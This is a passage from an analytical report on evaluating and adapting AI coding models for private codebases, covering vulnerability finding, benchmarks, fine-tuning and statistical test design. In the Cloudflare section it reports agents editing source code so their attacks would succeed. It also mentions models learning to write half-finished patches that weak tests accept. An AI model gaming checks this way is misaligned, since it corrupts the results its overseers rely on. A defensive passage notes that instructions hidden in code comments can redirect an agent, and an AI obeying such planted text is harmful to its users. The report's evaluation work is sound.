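The experiment probably overstates the value of an expert's rules, because the researchers supplied the very invariant that each bug broke. An expert reviewing a new controller might write down 50 rules, of which the code breaks two, and miss a third that it also breaks. Suppose that the expert's list includes the broken rule for a share *c* of the bugs, and that irrelevant rules neither help nor distract the model. For code review, the expected result on these 21 bugs is then

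$$\text{bugs found} \approx 11 + 9c$$

If the list covers half of the broken rules, the model finds 15 or 16 bugs rather than 20. A company can estimate *c* for its own experts by asking one to write rules without looking at old bug reports, then counting how many of the reported bugs broke a rule on the list.

A longer list may also produce more false alarms. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the score depended on whether any exposed the bug, so the results can't show how many false alarms an engineer would have had to check.

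Stating invariants may matter less as models get better at inferring them. Mythos 5.2 found 15 bugs without any help, so the invariants could add at most six more. But models have probably trained on the detailed public documentation for SQL, image formats and compression formats. The lift company's two-second limit on "open doors" commands has no public documentation, so a better model would still need to be told about it.

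Some rules are so well known that a model doesn't need an expert to supply them. In a separate search for new bugs, Anthropic's code review found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let unverified firmware run. As with the Botan flaw, the broken rule was common knowledge. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) credits a team at NVIDIA with finding another way past the checks on firmware updates.

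Even experts sometimes lack the current specification. The security firm NCC Group (2023) had to check part of Caliptra's code against an outdated version because only members of the standards group could see the latest draft. For a closed product, a specification may never have been written.

### When deployment decides whether code is safe

AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces a large-scale equivalent of the two-board task for cloud software. Its Deception Benchmark tests whether a model can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. About half of the 9,695 scored samples are vulnerable. The answer depends on a small difference in the code in 6,988 samples, and on where the code runs in the other 2,707. For example, a program may appear to let an outsider reach an internal server, but a network rule blocks the connection.

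AWS tested 12 models, first by asking directly and then by asking for proof that an attack would work. Three of them show the range:

| Model and prompt | Safe code flagged (%) | Real flaws missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, proof | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 81.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4, proof | 10.1 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 92.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, proof | 58.6 | 23.1 |

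No model kept both error rates below 10%, the limit AWS set for practical use. False alarms would be more of a burden in a real codebase, where far fewer than half of the suspicious passages are exploitable. If one in ten were exploitable, only about 27% of the alarms from Opus 5 with the proof prompt would be correct.

AWS says the 2,707 deployment cases were harder than the rest, though it gives no separate error rates for them. Models flagged the code and ignored the network rule next to it. This suggests that adding a threat model to the prompt may not fix the problem, since the prompt already contained the relevant fact. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, one additional statement nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found.

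The difference may come from the models' tasks. An invariant gives a model something to try to break, and Anthropic's model could keep trying until an input worked. In the AWS benchmark, a model had to conclude from one reading that an attack would fail, and no single experiment can confirm that code is safe. AWS also made samples harder when models answered them correctly and discarded the easy ones, so its error rates probably overstate how often models err on ordinary code. AWS didn't test systems that use tools and several rounds of checking.

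Models have similar difficulty judging how serious a flaw is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) compares Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings for 27 published flaws with those from outside scorers and the software's maintainers. Mythos Preview had rated 13 too high and one too low. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for coordinating tasks, as critical, but the maintainers gave the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A threat model would have recorded who holds such credentials.

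### Mythos Preview on Cloudflare's code

Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories in the spring of 2026. This makes its experience more relevant to closed code than most published work. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) doesn't give the number of bugs the model found. *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, an article in the Swedish trade publication etn.se, gives a total of 2,000, including 400 of high or critical severity, based on figures that Anthropic released.

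Cloudflare was most impressed by the model's ability to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack and prove that it worked. Other models found many of the same flaws, but often stopped before showing that anyone could exploit them.

Models also tended to report problems whether or not the code had any, and findings hedged with words like "possibly" far outnumbered solid ones. Mythos Preview hedged less than earlier models. False alarms were more common in C and C++, which is a problem for firmware makers.

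Cloudflare got poor results from asking one agent to search a whole repository. It estimates that a single session could usefully cover about 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository, so it divided the work into stages that resemble an expert's procedure. Some agents read the code and describe its entry points and trust boundaries. About 50 others then search in parallel, each for one type of flaw in one area. A separate agent tries to disprove every finding. Others check whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw, which Cloudflare considers the most important stage.

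Cloudflare requires its searching agents to state a threat model, naming the attacker and the boundary that the flaw crosses, before they can report anything (*Build your own vulnerability harness*, 2026). This eliminated empty reports, such as one that someone with write access to a database can write to it. Agents also sometimes edited the source code to make their attacks work, so Cloudflare now runs each proof on an unmodified copy.

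By June 2026, the search system had produced 20,799 candidates, of which 12,057 (58%) remained after the attempt to disprove them. Cloudflare added findings from another system, bringing the total to 13,841. It then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 reports that were low-risk or filed against the wrong repository, leaving 7,245 for its engineers. These totals come from several models and more than 100 repositories, so they don't measure the performance of Mythos Preview alone.

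Cloudflare says better descriptions from the first stage helped cut the share of findings rejected at validation from 40% to 11%. The drop is limited evidence for threat models because the company was also revising its prompts and changing models over the same period. A more lenient validator would also have lowered the rejection rate.

The agents could ask people for missing tools, test machines or configuration files, and had made 25,472 such requests across 128 repositories, or about 200 per repository. Handling requests like these will probably take a lot of time at a company with unusual hardware.

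Cloudflare doesn't estimate how many flaws it missed, because nobody has a complete list. It found that a single run of its early system caught only about half of the bugs that several runs caught together. It had no matched set of public repositories, so its account can't be used to calculate a transfer gap.

### Experts are scarce, and they disagree

Anthropic has run short of people who can check findings. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them by late May 2026. The people needed for a threat model are even harder to find. Any security firm can supply a reviewer for public code, but only a few engineers may know why a lift controller behaves as it does.

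Experts also disagree about how serious a problem is. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in MinIO, a data storage program, as critical. An outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO's developers settled on medium. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a method for assessing AI systems, acknowledges that its risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and may vary between analysts. If a company tests only the highest-ranked risks, two teams could build quite different benchmarks for the same product and prefer different models.

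If two experts work separately, the differences between their lists can help estimate how many rules both have missed. Suppose one lists 20 rules for the lift controller, another lists 25, and ten appear on both lists. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate fish populations, gives a total of 20 × 25 / 10 = 50 rules, of which the two experts have found 35. The true number is probably higher, because both experts will have thought of the obvious rules, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

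A more serious objection is that a threat model can hide any threat its writers didn't think of, because nobody writes a test for that threat and the AI model gets a clean report. A checklist such as STRIDE can expose some of these omissions. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) used STRIDE to examine six public benchmarks of attacks on language models and found that none tested service disruption. A lift company would quickly notice that omission. STRIDE would be less help in noticing that the two-second rule for door commands was untested, because the rule is too specific to appear on any general list.

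Anthropic's experiment also shows why a search shouldn't stop at the listed rules. While looking for the 21 known bugs, the models found 316 others in the same old versions, according to a model Anthropic used to check the findings. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, warns that agents may lose some of their advantages if people make them follow the human review process too closely. Cloudflare addresses this by letting an agent that notices something outside its assignment start another agent to investigate. About 9% of its tasks start this way. A company could also run part of each evaluation without showing the AI the company's threat model.

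### Can models write the threat model?

If language models could write good threat models, the shortage of experts would matter much less. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) proposes using them to generate attack trees, which are diagrams that break a threat into the steps needed to carry it out. Traditional tools rely on experts to build and maintain lists of threats, which is slow when every vehicle has different parts.

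*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests a narrower skill. It compares how well general models and models adapted to telecommunications or security sort threats into the STRIDE categories, using six threats that together cover all six categories. Sorting a threat that somebody has already described is much easier than noticing it in a new product, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could write a threat model for a lift.

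Cloudflare goes further and has its agents write the threat model for each repository. They start from about ten general types of flaw and add new ones to suit the code. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a related system, CODE-AUGUR, in which a model writes its proposed invariants into the source code as runtime checks. These make the model's assumptions easier to test, and an engineer can read them and say which are wrong. But an invariant inferred from code may describe what the program does rather than what it should do. For example, if the controller accepts door commands up to a minute old, a model could easily conclude that one minute is the intended limit.

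Internal documents help the model only if they are accurate. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, argues that people should lead threat modelling because company documents are often outdated, incomplete or contradictory, and a model may rely on a diagram of a system that no longer exists. Czarniak works for Mandiant, which sells threat modelling, but the problem is real for any company with old products. The lift company's wiki might still give the limit for door commands as 60 seconds, years after an engineer cut it to two. A model that checked the faulty code against the wiki would find that they agreed, so it might miss the fault.

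## What does adapting a model to closed code involve, and does it help?

Domain adaptation means changing a model, its context or its tools so that it works better on one kind of code. A light form is writing down a company's rules for the model, while heavier forms train the model on the company's own code. Google has published good evidence that this training helps its developers, but there seems to be no public test of whether it works better than giving a newer general model good tools.

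The first three methods below leave the model's weights alone. These are the numbers that it learned in training. The other three change them.

| Method | What changes | What it needs | Cause of the gap it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written context | the prompt | rules that engineers keep up to date | unfamiliar code |
| Retrieval | the prompt | searchable, current code and documents | unfamiliar code |
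| Internal tools | the harness | access to the build system, code search and test devices | a poor environment |
| Fine-tuning | some or all weights | requests paired with good answers | unfamiliar code and conventions |
| Continued pre-training | usually all weights | a very large body of code and documents | unfamiliar code |
| Reinforcement learning | some or all weights | tasks that run, with reliable tests | unfamiliar code and tools |

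These methods may raise a model's score on closed code, which narrows the gap with its public score, but contamination inflates the public score as much as before.

### Context, retrieval and tools

Agents usually load a context file, often called AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files improved success rates by 2.4% on average, and AI-written files lowered them by 0.5% to 2%, but any of these differences could be due to chance. The AI-written files also raised costs by 20 to 23%. The agents followed the files' instructions, which led them to explore and test more, but general overviews of the repository didn't help.

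These projects were public, and a file that repeats a public README adds little. A context file can add more when the code is closed. Meta (2026) had more than 50 specialised agents read one of its data pipelines, which has over 4,100 files, and write 59 context files about it. In preliminary tests, agents with these files made 40% fewer tool calls per task. That saves money but doesn't show that they solved more tasks. Meta says the files contain knowledge that previously only its engineers had, but agents that read only code can only write down what they can infer from it.

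A company can let the agent look things up instead of loading everything at the start, and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares this strategy with others. In retrieval, a search system splits the company's code and documents into pieces, picks those that best match the request and adds them to the prompt. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, describe the results as mixed, depending on how good the search is. Splitting code can also hide a connection between two parts of a program. In Czarniak's example, a program takes in unsafe data on line 10 and makes it safe on line 500. A model that gets only the first piece may report a flaw that doesn't exist.

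Internal tools help when an agent fails because it can't start the build system, as model B may have done in the lift company's test. Training the model on lift code would be expensive and wouldn't fix that failure. Meta's Harvest results also favour tools. Models solved more tasks with a richer harness, and context files no longer helped once they had it.

### How does training change a model?

In fine-tuning, a company continues a model's training on examples of good work, such as a reviewer's comment paired with the edit that resolved it. A cheaper version called LoRA leaves each original table of weights *W* unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

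$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, then *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. With *r* = 16, the company trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026) found that LoRA improved models with about a billion parameters (weights) more than changing their prompts did. Models that small may make poor use of long prompts, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

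In continued pre-training, the model keeps learning to predict the next piece of text, as in its original training, from ordinary code and documents. In an early example, ChipNeMo (2023), NVIDIA trained Llama 2 models further on chip-design documents and code. General models were much weaker then, so its results are weak evidence of whether such training is worthwhile now.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. The company doesn't have to supply good answers, but it does need tasks whose code builds and tests it can trust, which took Meta a lot of work to produce for Harvest. If the tests accept half-finished patches, the model will learn to write them.

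### Google's before-and-after test

Kini and colleagues describe Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini that Google trained further on about a trillion tokens of internal data. The data included code reviews, design documents, bug fixes and records of editing sessions. Google's monorepo has billions of lines of code and relies heavily on in-house libraries and tools.

Part of this data addresses the problem of unfamiliar build systems. When a developer's build failed and later succeeded, Google paired the error message with the edits made in between. This gave it millions of examples of build repairs that nobody had to label. Few companies could do the same. If the lift company has five million lines of code, at about ten tokens per line, it has 50 million tokens, or one 20,000th of Google's dataset.

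In September 2025, Google ran a blind test with 29,000 developers over seven working days, randomly giving them either ordinary Gemini or the adapted version, mostly in the form of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In relative terms, the adapted model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, developers accepted 4.5% more of its code blocks, and the accepted code was 17% more likely to survive into the final submission. The ordinary model needed more turns to get internal build rules and imports right.

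A randomized test on real work is better evidence than any benchmark score, but this one may somewhat overstate the benefit. Some developers in the control group looked for ways to get the adapted model back, so they had evidently used it before and may have developed habits that suited it. Developers may also have accepted incorrect code.

On fixed benchmarks, the gains were smaller. The adapted model scored 5% higher than ordinary Gemini on Google's internal engineering tasks, 4% higher on internal code changes and 5% higher on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. By this measure, adaptation made the model better at Google's code but did not narrow the gap between its public and internal scores. For example, if the public score had been 60% and the internal score 40%, raising each by 5% would have given 63% and 42%, widening the gap from 20 points to 21.

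Kini and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the study. They also didn't compare the adapted model with retrieval. A general model with a good search of Google's documentation might have achieved some of the same improvement.

### Models for industrial code

In *InCoder-32B*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a new model for industrial programming. It has 32 billion parameters and covers chip design, GPU programs, firmware, compiler optimisation and 3D modelling. Pre-training used code from public repositories, technical literature and websites. A middle stage added longer inputs, synthetic questions and debugging sessions.

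The last stage used 2.5 million examples that the researchers checked by running them. For firmware, they compiled each program for a common microcontroller and ran it in an emulator. When a program failed, they gave a model the error messages, had it write a repair and kept both attempts as training data. On most of the nine industrial benchmarks, scores rose as the data for this stage increased from 83 million to 250 million tokens. InCoder-32B is a test of adaptation to industrial fields, not to one company's codebase, because the original code came from public sources.

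Wu, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) built *CodeSkill* from an existing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They had that model summarise successful and failed attempts at programming tasks as reusable skills, then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to apply them. The training tasks came from two general software-engineering datasets. The table compares CodeSkill and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, on some of the industrial benchmarks.

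| Task | InCoder-32B | CodeSkill | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip modules that work on the first attempt (%) | 62.7 | 66.2 | 33.5 |
| Whole chip systems that compile on the first attempt (%) | 10.0 | 43.8 | 41.2 |
| 3D models, overlap with the correct shape (%) | 53.5 | 56.3 | 32.4 |
| Faster GPU programs, hardest level (%) | 14.0 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Optimised assembly code, correct (%) | 91.0 | 95.0 | 88.0 |
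| Optimised assembly code, average speed-up | 1.3× | 1.2× | 4.6× |
| Firmware that passes in the emulator (%) | 35.2 | 93.4 | 79.0 |

InCoder-32B clearly beats the general model on chip modules, 3D models and GPU programs. In one example, Claude wrote a GPU program that set a value to 262,144, above the hardware limit of 65,535, so the program couldn't run. InCoder-32B arranged the work differently and stayed within the limit.

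GLM-5, an open general model, scored 90.2% on firmware, 44 points higher than InCoder-32B. Four other open general models scored between about 70% and 90%. Of InCoder-32B's firmware failures, 47% came from calls to library functions that were undefined or had the wrong type. Build tools report these mistakes, so an agent that could read the error messages might have fixed many of them without more training.

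CodeSkill's firmware score is hard to explain, because its training data wasn't about firmware and two newer Qwen coding models scored only 9% and 15% on the same benchmark. Even a version that learned only from failed attempts scored 75.4%. Wu and colleagues don't give the original model's scores on the industrial benchmarks, so it is unclear how much their method added. If general practice at planning and debugging produced most of the gain, a company may not need to train a model on firmware to get good firmware from it.

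These comparisons don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. InCoder-32B's lead over Sonnet 4.6 on chip modules may not hold against them.

### Does training for one benchmark improve other coding?

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own bug fixes will probably see the model score higher on bug fixes, but that may not mean the model has become better at programming in general. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, examined seven public models that other developers had trained to do well on SWE-bench. These models scored 13 to 33 points higher on SWE-bench than the models they were trained from.

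The researchers then gave them three other kinds of task from Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a function from its description, complete a half-written one and repair a broken one. A fourth test used programming-contest problems. The adapted models did worse than the originals in 18 of the 28 comparisons and better in ten.

Many of the differences were small, and a change of a few points could be chance because each Django score comes from one run on at most 359 tasks. But all ten changes larger than five points were losses. Six of those came from two models that sometimes ignored the instructions about how to answer. One of them, OpenHands LM 32B, had gained 30 points on SWE-bench but lost 33 on Django repairs.

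Shibaev and colleagues found the same pattern in six models they fine-tuned themselves. All six improved on the task they were trained on, but they did worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks. A model trained to complete functions gained 14.5 points on completion and lost 22.8 on repair.

The study used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and gave them no harness. Its result applies most directly to a company that trains a small open model on one kind of internal work. It doesn't show that the strongest models' coding scores are meaningless, because AI companies train those models on a much broader mix of tasks.

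Such a company should test the adapted model on work that began after the training data ended. Holding back a random tenth of old tasks isn't enough, because code within a company repeats, and the other nine tenths may contain near-copies of the answers. To reduce this problem, Shibaev and colleagues put classes (groups of functions) that inherit code from each other either all in the training data or all in the test data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) uses a benchmark of 45 problems taken from the training data itself, which can show what a model learned from that data but not how well it will handle future bugs.

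The company also needs to test the model on other kinds of work, including general public tasks, to find out which abilities it has lost. For a model trained on a private repository, Shibaev and colleagues recommend that people judge it on the actual job.

### What can adaptation cost?

Google's first attempt damaged Gemini's general skills badly. It took the fully pre-trained model and continued training it on internal data. The second attempt branched off from an earlier point in Gemini's training and mixed in some of the original training data:

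| Model | Data science (%) | Code from descriptions (%) | Competitive programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| First attempt | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Second attempt | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

The second attempt recovered most of the loss. The adapted model also scored 16% lower than ordinary Gemini on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Google could repair the damage this way because it made Gemini, but a customer usually has neither the original training data nor a half-trained version of the model.

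Models can lose skills in smaller adaptation projects too. *ReCatcher* (2025) reports that a CodeLlama model fine-tuned on the programming language Kotlin did about 13% worse on syntax errors in Python. A lift company that trains a model on C firmware should check that the model can still write the Python scripts that test the firmware.

Another risk is that the model reproduces secrets from its training data. Models have reproduced fixes from Django word for word, and one trained on a company's code could reproduce a password left in a file. A retrieval system can check whether a user may see a document before adding it to the prompt, but a trained model has no such check on what it memorised, so anyone who can use it might extract that material.

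Differentially private training limits this risk by adding noise, so that no single training example can affect the model much. In its simplest form, it guarantees for any output that

$$P(\text{output with the example}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{output without it})$$

A smaller ε gives more protection but usually a less accurate model. The guarantee weakens quickly if a secret appears in several examples. With ε = 1, one copy can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely, but ten copies can make it up to about 22,000 times as likely. Removing passwords before training is therefore still necessary.

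Even the light methods may send code to an outside provider. Czarniak recommends contracts under which the provider keeps no data, so that it can't train other models on the company's code or on flaws found in it. A company may also hold confidential manuals from a chip supplier that it has no right to share. A company that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send code or manuals to a provider, and a 32-billion-parameter model is much easier to run than the largest ones. But the company then can't use the strongest closed models.

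Agents with access to internal tools create risks of their own. Czarniak advises treating the codebase as untrusted, because an outsider could hide instructions to the agent in a comment or a third-party library. The agent should work in an isolated environment, with short-lived credentials that cover only the repository and branch it is working on.

### Is it better to wait for a stronger general model?

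The main argument against training is that it has to be repeated for each new model. Context files, search systems and tools mostly carry over to the next model, but a LoRA correction works only with the weights it was trained with. When Kini and colleagues published their results in May 2026, Gemini 3 was already available, but they reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro because their internal benchmark data was most complete for that model.

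Suppose that training adds *g* points to a model's score on company code, and that new general models gain *r* points a month on the same code. After *t* months, the adapted model is still ahead only if

$$g > r \times t$$

If training adds 6 points and general models gain 1.5 points a month, the advantage is gone after four months. Preparing the data and training the model could take that long. The calculation assumes the company doesn't repeat the training on each new model. Repeating it may keep the advantage, but the company has to pay for it each time.

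Better general models may help with some parts of the gap more than others, though. They will probably get better at reading unfamiliar code and recovering from build errors, but someone will still have to supply the company's unwritten rules. Writing those rules down is much cheaper than training, and stated rules helped a great deal in Anthropic's bug-finding experiment.

Training makes more sense when there is too much company-specific knowledge to write down or search quickly. For example, Google's developers use a feature that adjusts pasted code to fit the code around it. It has to respond within milliseconds, which leaves no time for an agent to search the documentation. Training may also suit a company that has its own programming language, or one that can't send code outside and needs better results from a small model.

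The lift company has 50 million tokens and a build system that nobody outside understands, so it would do better to start with the cheaper methods. It could give a general model a working build command, access to a test device and a short list of rules, then look at which tasks still fail. Fine-tuning on the company's code is worth trying if most of the failures come from misused in-house libraries despite good documentation, but it is unlikely to fix failures caused by missing requirements or unreliable tests.

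## How can an organisation measure transfer to its own code?

For most organisations, the cheapest reliable test is to run two or more models on the same recent tasks from their own code. The lift company would need such a test before paying for fine-tuning, and again afterwards to see whether it had helped. Four designs are common:

| Design | What the company does | What it can show | What it can't show |
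|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Runs a model on public tasks and on similar unreleased ones | Whether exposure has inflated the public score | How the model does on work unlike the public tasks |
| Past changes | Has agents redo changes that engineers have already made | Which model does best on that kind of work | Whether engineers would save time |
| Shadow run | Gives an agent new requests while engineers do the real work | How the agent does on current work, including requests that engineers later abandon | How engineers would work with it |
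| Live A/B test | Gives the agent to a random half of its engineers | Whether the agent changes the way people work | What caused the change, or how often rare, serious mistakes occur |

To choose a model, a company can ignore the public scores and compare the candidates on its own tasks. It needs matched controls only if it also wants to know how far to trust future public scores.

### Matched controls and the study of 20 models

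In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) built a matched control for part of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They wrote each new question by hand, using a randomly chosen original as a guide, and then checked in four ways that the two sets were alike.

Three models that predate TruthfulQA scored about the same on its questions and the new ones, so the new questions seemed equally hard. A program trained to tell the two sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who had to pick the new question out of three were right 31.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The fourth check compared the questions' meanings statistically.

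Some of the 20 newer models tested next scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the matched ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Of these three, Mistral had the smallest gap even though it had reproduced the most TruthfulQA answers in an earlier memorisation test. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a model's ability to recite answers may be a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

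The study used short multiple-choice questions and did not test repository-scale coding. Jarmak warns against using the 16-point gap, the largest among 20 models, to correct coding scores. The method would also be hard to repeat with coding tasks. To check that two sets are equally hard, an evaluator would need models from before the public set's release, and models that old solved almost none of the tasks in SWE-bench. A model that fails nearly every task in both sets will score about the same on each, even if one set is harder.

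Some benchmarks show almost no gap between public and private results. *GIM* (2026), whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, has a public and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model did notably better on the public part. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, but also shows that the question is hard to study, because in one of its datasets no model was old enough to serve as an uncontaminated comparison for 9 of the 11 benchmarks.

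An organisation can also rewrite public tasks instead of writing new ones. *CleanScore* (2026) tests a model on each public question in its original form and in two rewritten forms with the same facts and answer. Rewriting can accidentally make a question harder, so *CleanScore* also rewrites questions that were never public and measures how much the score changes on those. It reports contamination only if the drop on public questions is too large for the rewriting to explain. This method detects memory of a question's wording but can miss memory of its solution. A model that remembers how Django's developers fixed a bug would still know the fix after someone rewrote the bug report.

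To apply the idea to its own code, the lift company would look for open-source firmware projects in C with similar bug reports, patch sizes and amounts of code to search. It would also have to decide which differences to leave in. For example, if its own tasks run in its own build system and the public ones use Make, the gap will include the effect of the unfamiliar build system unless engineers supply a working build command for both.

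### How many tasks does a comparison need?

Two models should attempt the same tasks, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison removes the effect of this shared difficulty. McNemar's test, the standard method for pass-or-fail results, uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two models solved.

Let *D* be the share of tasks on which the models disagree in this way, and *d* the difference between their true scores. The number of tasks needed is roughly

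$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times D}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. To detect a 5-point difference between models that disagree on 20% of tasks, a company needs

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.20}{0.05^2} \approx 630$$

In a typical result, one model would solve 79 tasks that the other failed and fail 47 that the other solved. If each model were tested on different tasks and the true scores were 60% and 65%, the company would need about 1,500 tasks per model.

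Few teams have 630 tasks. Suppose a team has 100, and the two models disagree on 20 of them. One model has to win at least 15 of the 20 for the result to be significant at the 5% level, which is a lead of at least 10 points. If the true lead is 5 points, the chance of a significant result is only about 18%, and that result would overstate the lead by a factor of two or more. A 12–8 split gives a 4-point lead with an interval from about −5 to 13 points, so the team can't conclude that one model is better or that they are equal.

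With 100 tasks, the team can reliably detect differences of about 12 points or more, and can estimate one model's pass rate to within 10 points. They would easily detect the 25-point gap in the earlier example, where model A solved 70% of the lift company's tasks and model B solved 45%. If two models have similar pass rates, the team can reasonably choose the cheaper or faster one.

Repeating the runs also helps. In one of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led another by 5.4 points on five tasks, mostly because of a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead had shrunk to 0.35 points and the difference on that task had disappeared. But repeats only reduce randomness within each task, so they can't replace a larger and more varied set of tasks.

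### How Benchmark Factory builds a benchmark

A company with years of recorded changes can turn them into tasks automatically. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Meta uses an AI agent to do this.

The building agent searches Meta's records of merged changes and writes a query that selects some of them. For each change, the model under test gets the title, the summary and the code as it stood before the change. REAP, Meta's other system, uses developers' original requests instead of titles and summaries. If the change came with tests, they can be used to grade the model's patch. The five benchmarks in the study had no recorded fail-to-pass tests, so GPT-5.5 compared each patch with the engineers' own and scored it from 0 to 100. A patch passed if its score reached a threshold between 60 and 80.

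The building agent then runs several models whose relative strength it has been told. For most of the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 was in the top tier, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the middle and Opus 4.5 at the bottom. It accepts the benchmark only if the results pass two checks:

- Every model beats every model in a lower tier by at least 5 points.
- Every model scores between 10% and 85%, so that the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy to separate them.

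Shahidi and colleagues call these checks "label-free" because nobody has to mark the right answer to each task. A third check, for low variation between repeated runs, was not used because each round ran only once.

When a benchmark fails, the agent reads the records of individual runs to find the cause, then tries a repair. It must start with the repairs least able to fit the benchmark to the models. It first rewrites the query, then changes how it presents the tasks, fixes technical faults and removes defective tasks. It may move the pass threshold only after trying these repairs. It cannot change the grader or the expected order of the models without evidence from outside the benchmark. It also sets aside about a fifth of the tasks and may not use them to guide repairs. After five failed rounds, a person takes over. A round takes about 480 agent runs and can finish within a few hours.

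### Five groups of developers

Meta built benchmarks for five groups of developers, each working in one product area. The benchmarks had between 52 and 180 tasks each, and all but one benchmark needed repairs.

For the second group, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 at first scored 70% and 68%, too close together for the benchmark to pass. The agent rewrote its query to select changes of at least 50 lines across three to six files, which replaced 81 of the 96 tasks used for the checks. Opus then scored 67% and Sonnet 59%, and the benchmark passed.

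In the first group's benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 0% because somebody had entered an invalid name for the model, so it never ran. The agent building the benchmark treated the score as a lack of ability and lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60. Meta accepted the benchmark and later had to withdraw it. The agent must now check that a model ran properly before interpreting its score, and a person reviews every acceptance.

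For the fifth group, the test machines couldn't load all the repositories, so the agent used only five projects. A bottom-tier model kept beating a middle-tier one, and Meta rejected the benchmark. Once the machines could load everything, a new version passed without repairs. By then Meta had updated its list of models, so nobody compared those two models again.

### Did the benchmarks work on new models?

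The benchmarks had been adjusted until a few Claude models ranked in the expected order, so agreement on those models is weak evidence. Shahidi and colleagues therefore froze each benchmark's rules, drew new tasks and tested two models from another company. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9). The interval's width implies that one model passed and the other failed on roughly a fifth of the tasks, as in the sample-size example.

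GPT-5.5 did the grading, so part of the gain may come from bias towards its own patches. GPT-5.4 also failed to produce a patch slightly more often than GPT-5.5. On tasks where both models produced a patch, the gain was 3.9 points.

A second comparison avoids self-preference by testing the same Claude model, Opus 4.7, at two levels of reasoning effort. The model passed 60.6% of tasks at high effort and 54.4% at low effort. Nine of the ten comparisons across the five groups went in the expected direction, but no group had enough tasks to be convincing alone.

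Three engineers also reviewed 30 of the tasks. They rated 15 as good, nine as acceptable and six as poor. Of the grader's 58 verdicts on these tasks, they judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed a patch for missing a detail, such as the order of a list, that the task description did not mention. Such errors make every model look worse than it is. The true error rate may be higher than 5 in 58, because the engineers could read the grader's reasoning before judging its verdicts and only one engineer rated each task.

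The choice of grader strongly affects the pass rate. On two other benchmarks from the same system, a Claude grader scored patches about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, although both ranked the agents in the same order. A pass rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean an agent can do 60% of a team's work.

### Deliberately broken benchmarks

The researchers also broke the benchmarks on purpose to see whether the checks would notice. The pass rates below cover four models:

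| Deliberate fault | Pass rates (%) | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Only trivial tasks, with up to five changed lines | 91–95 | Difficulty and order |
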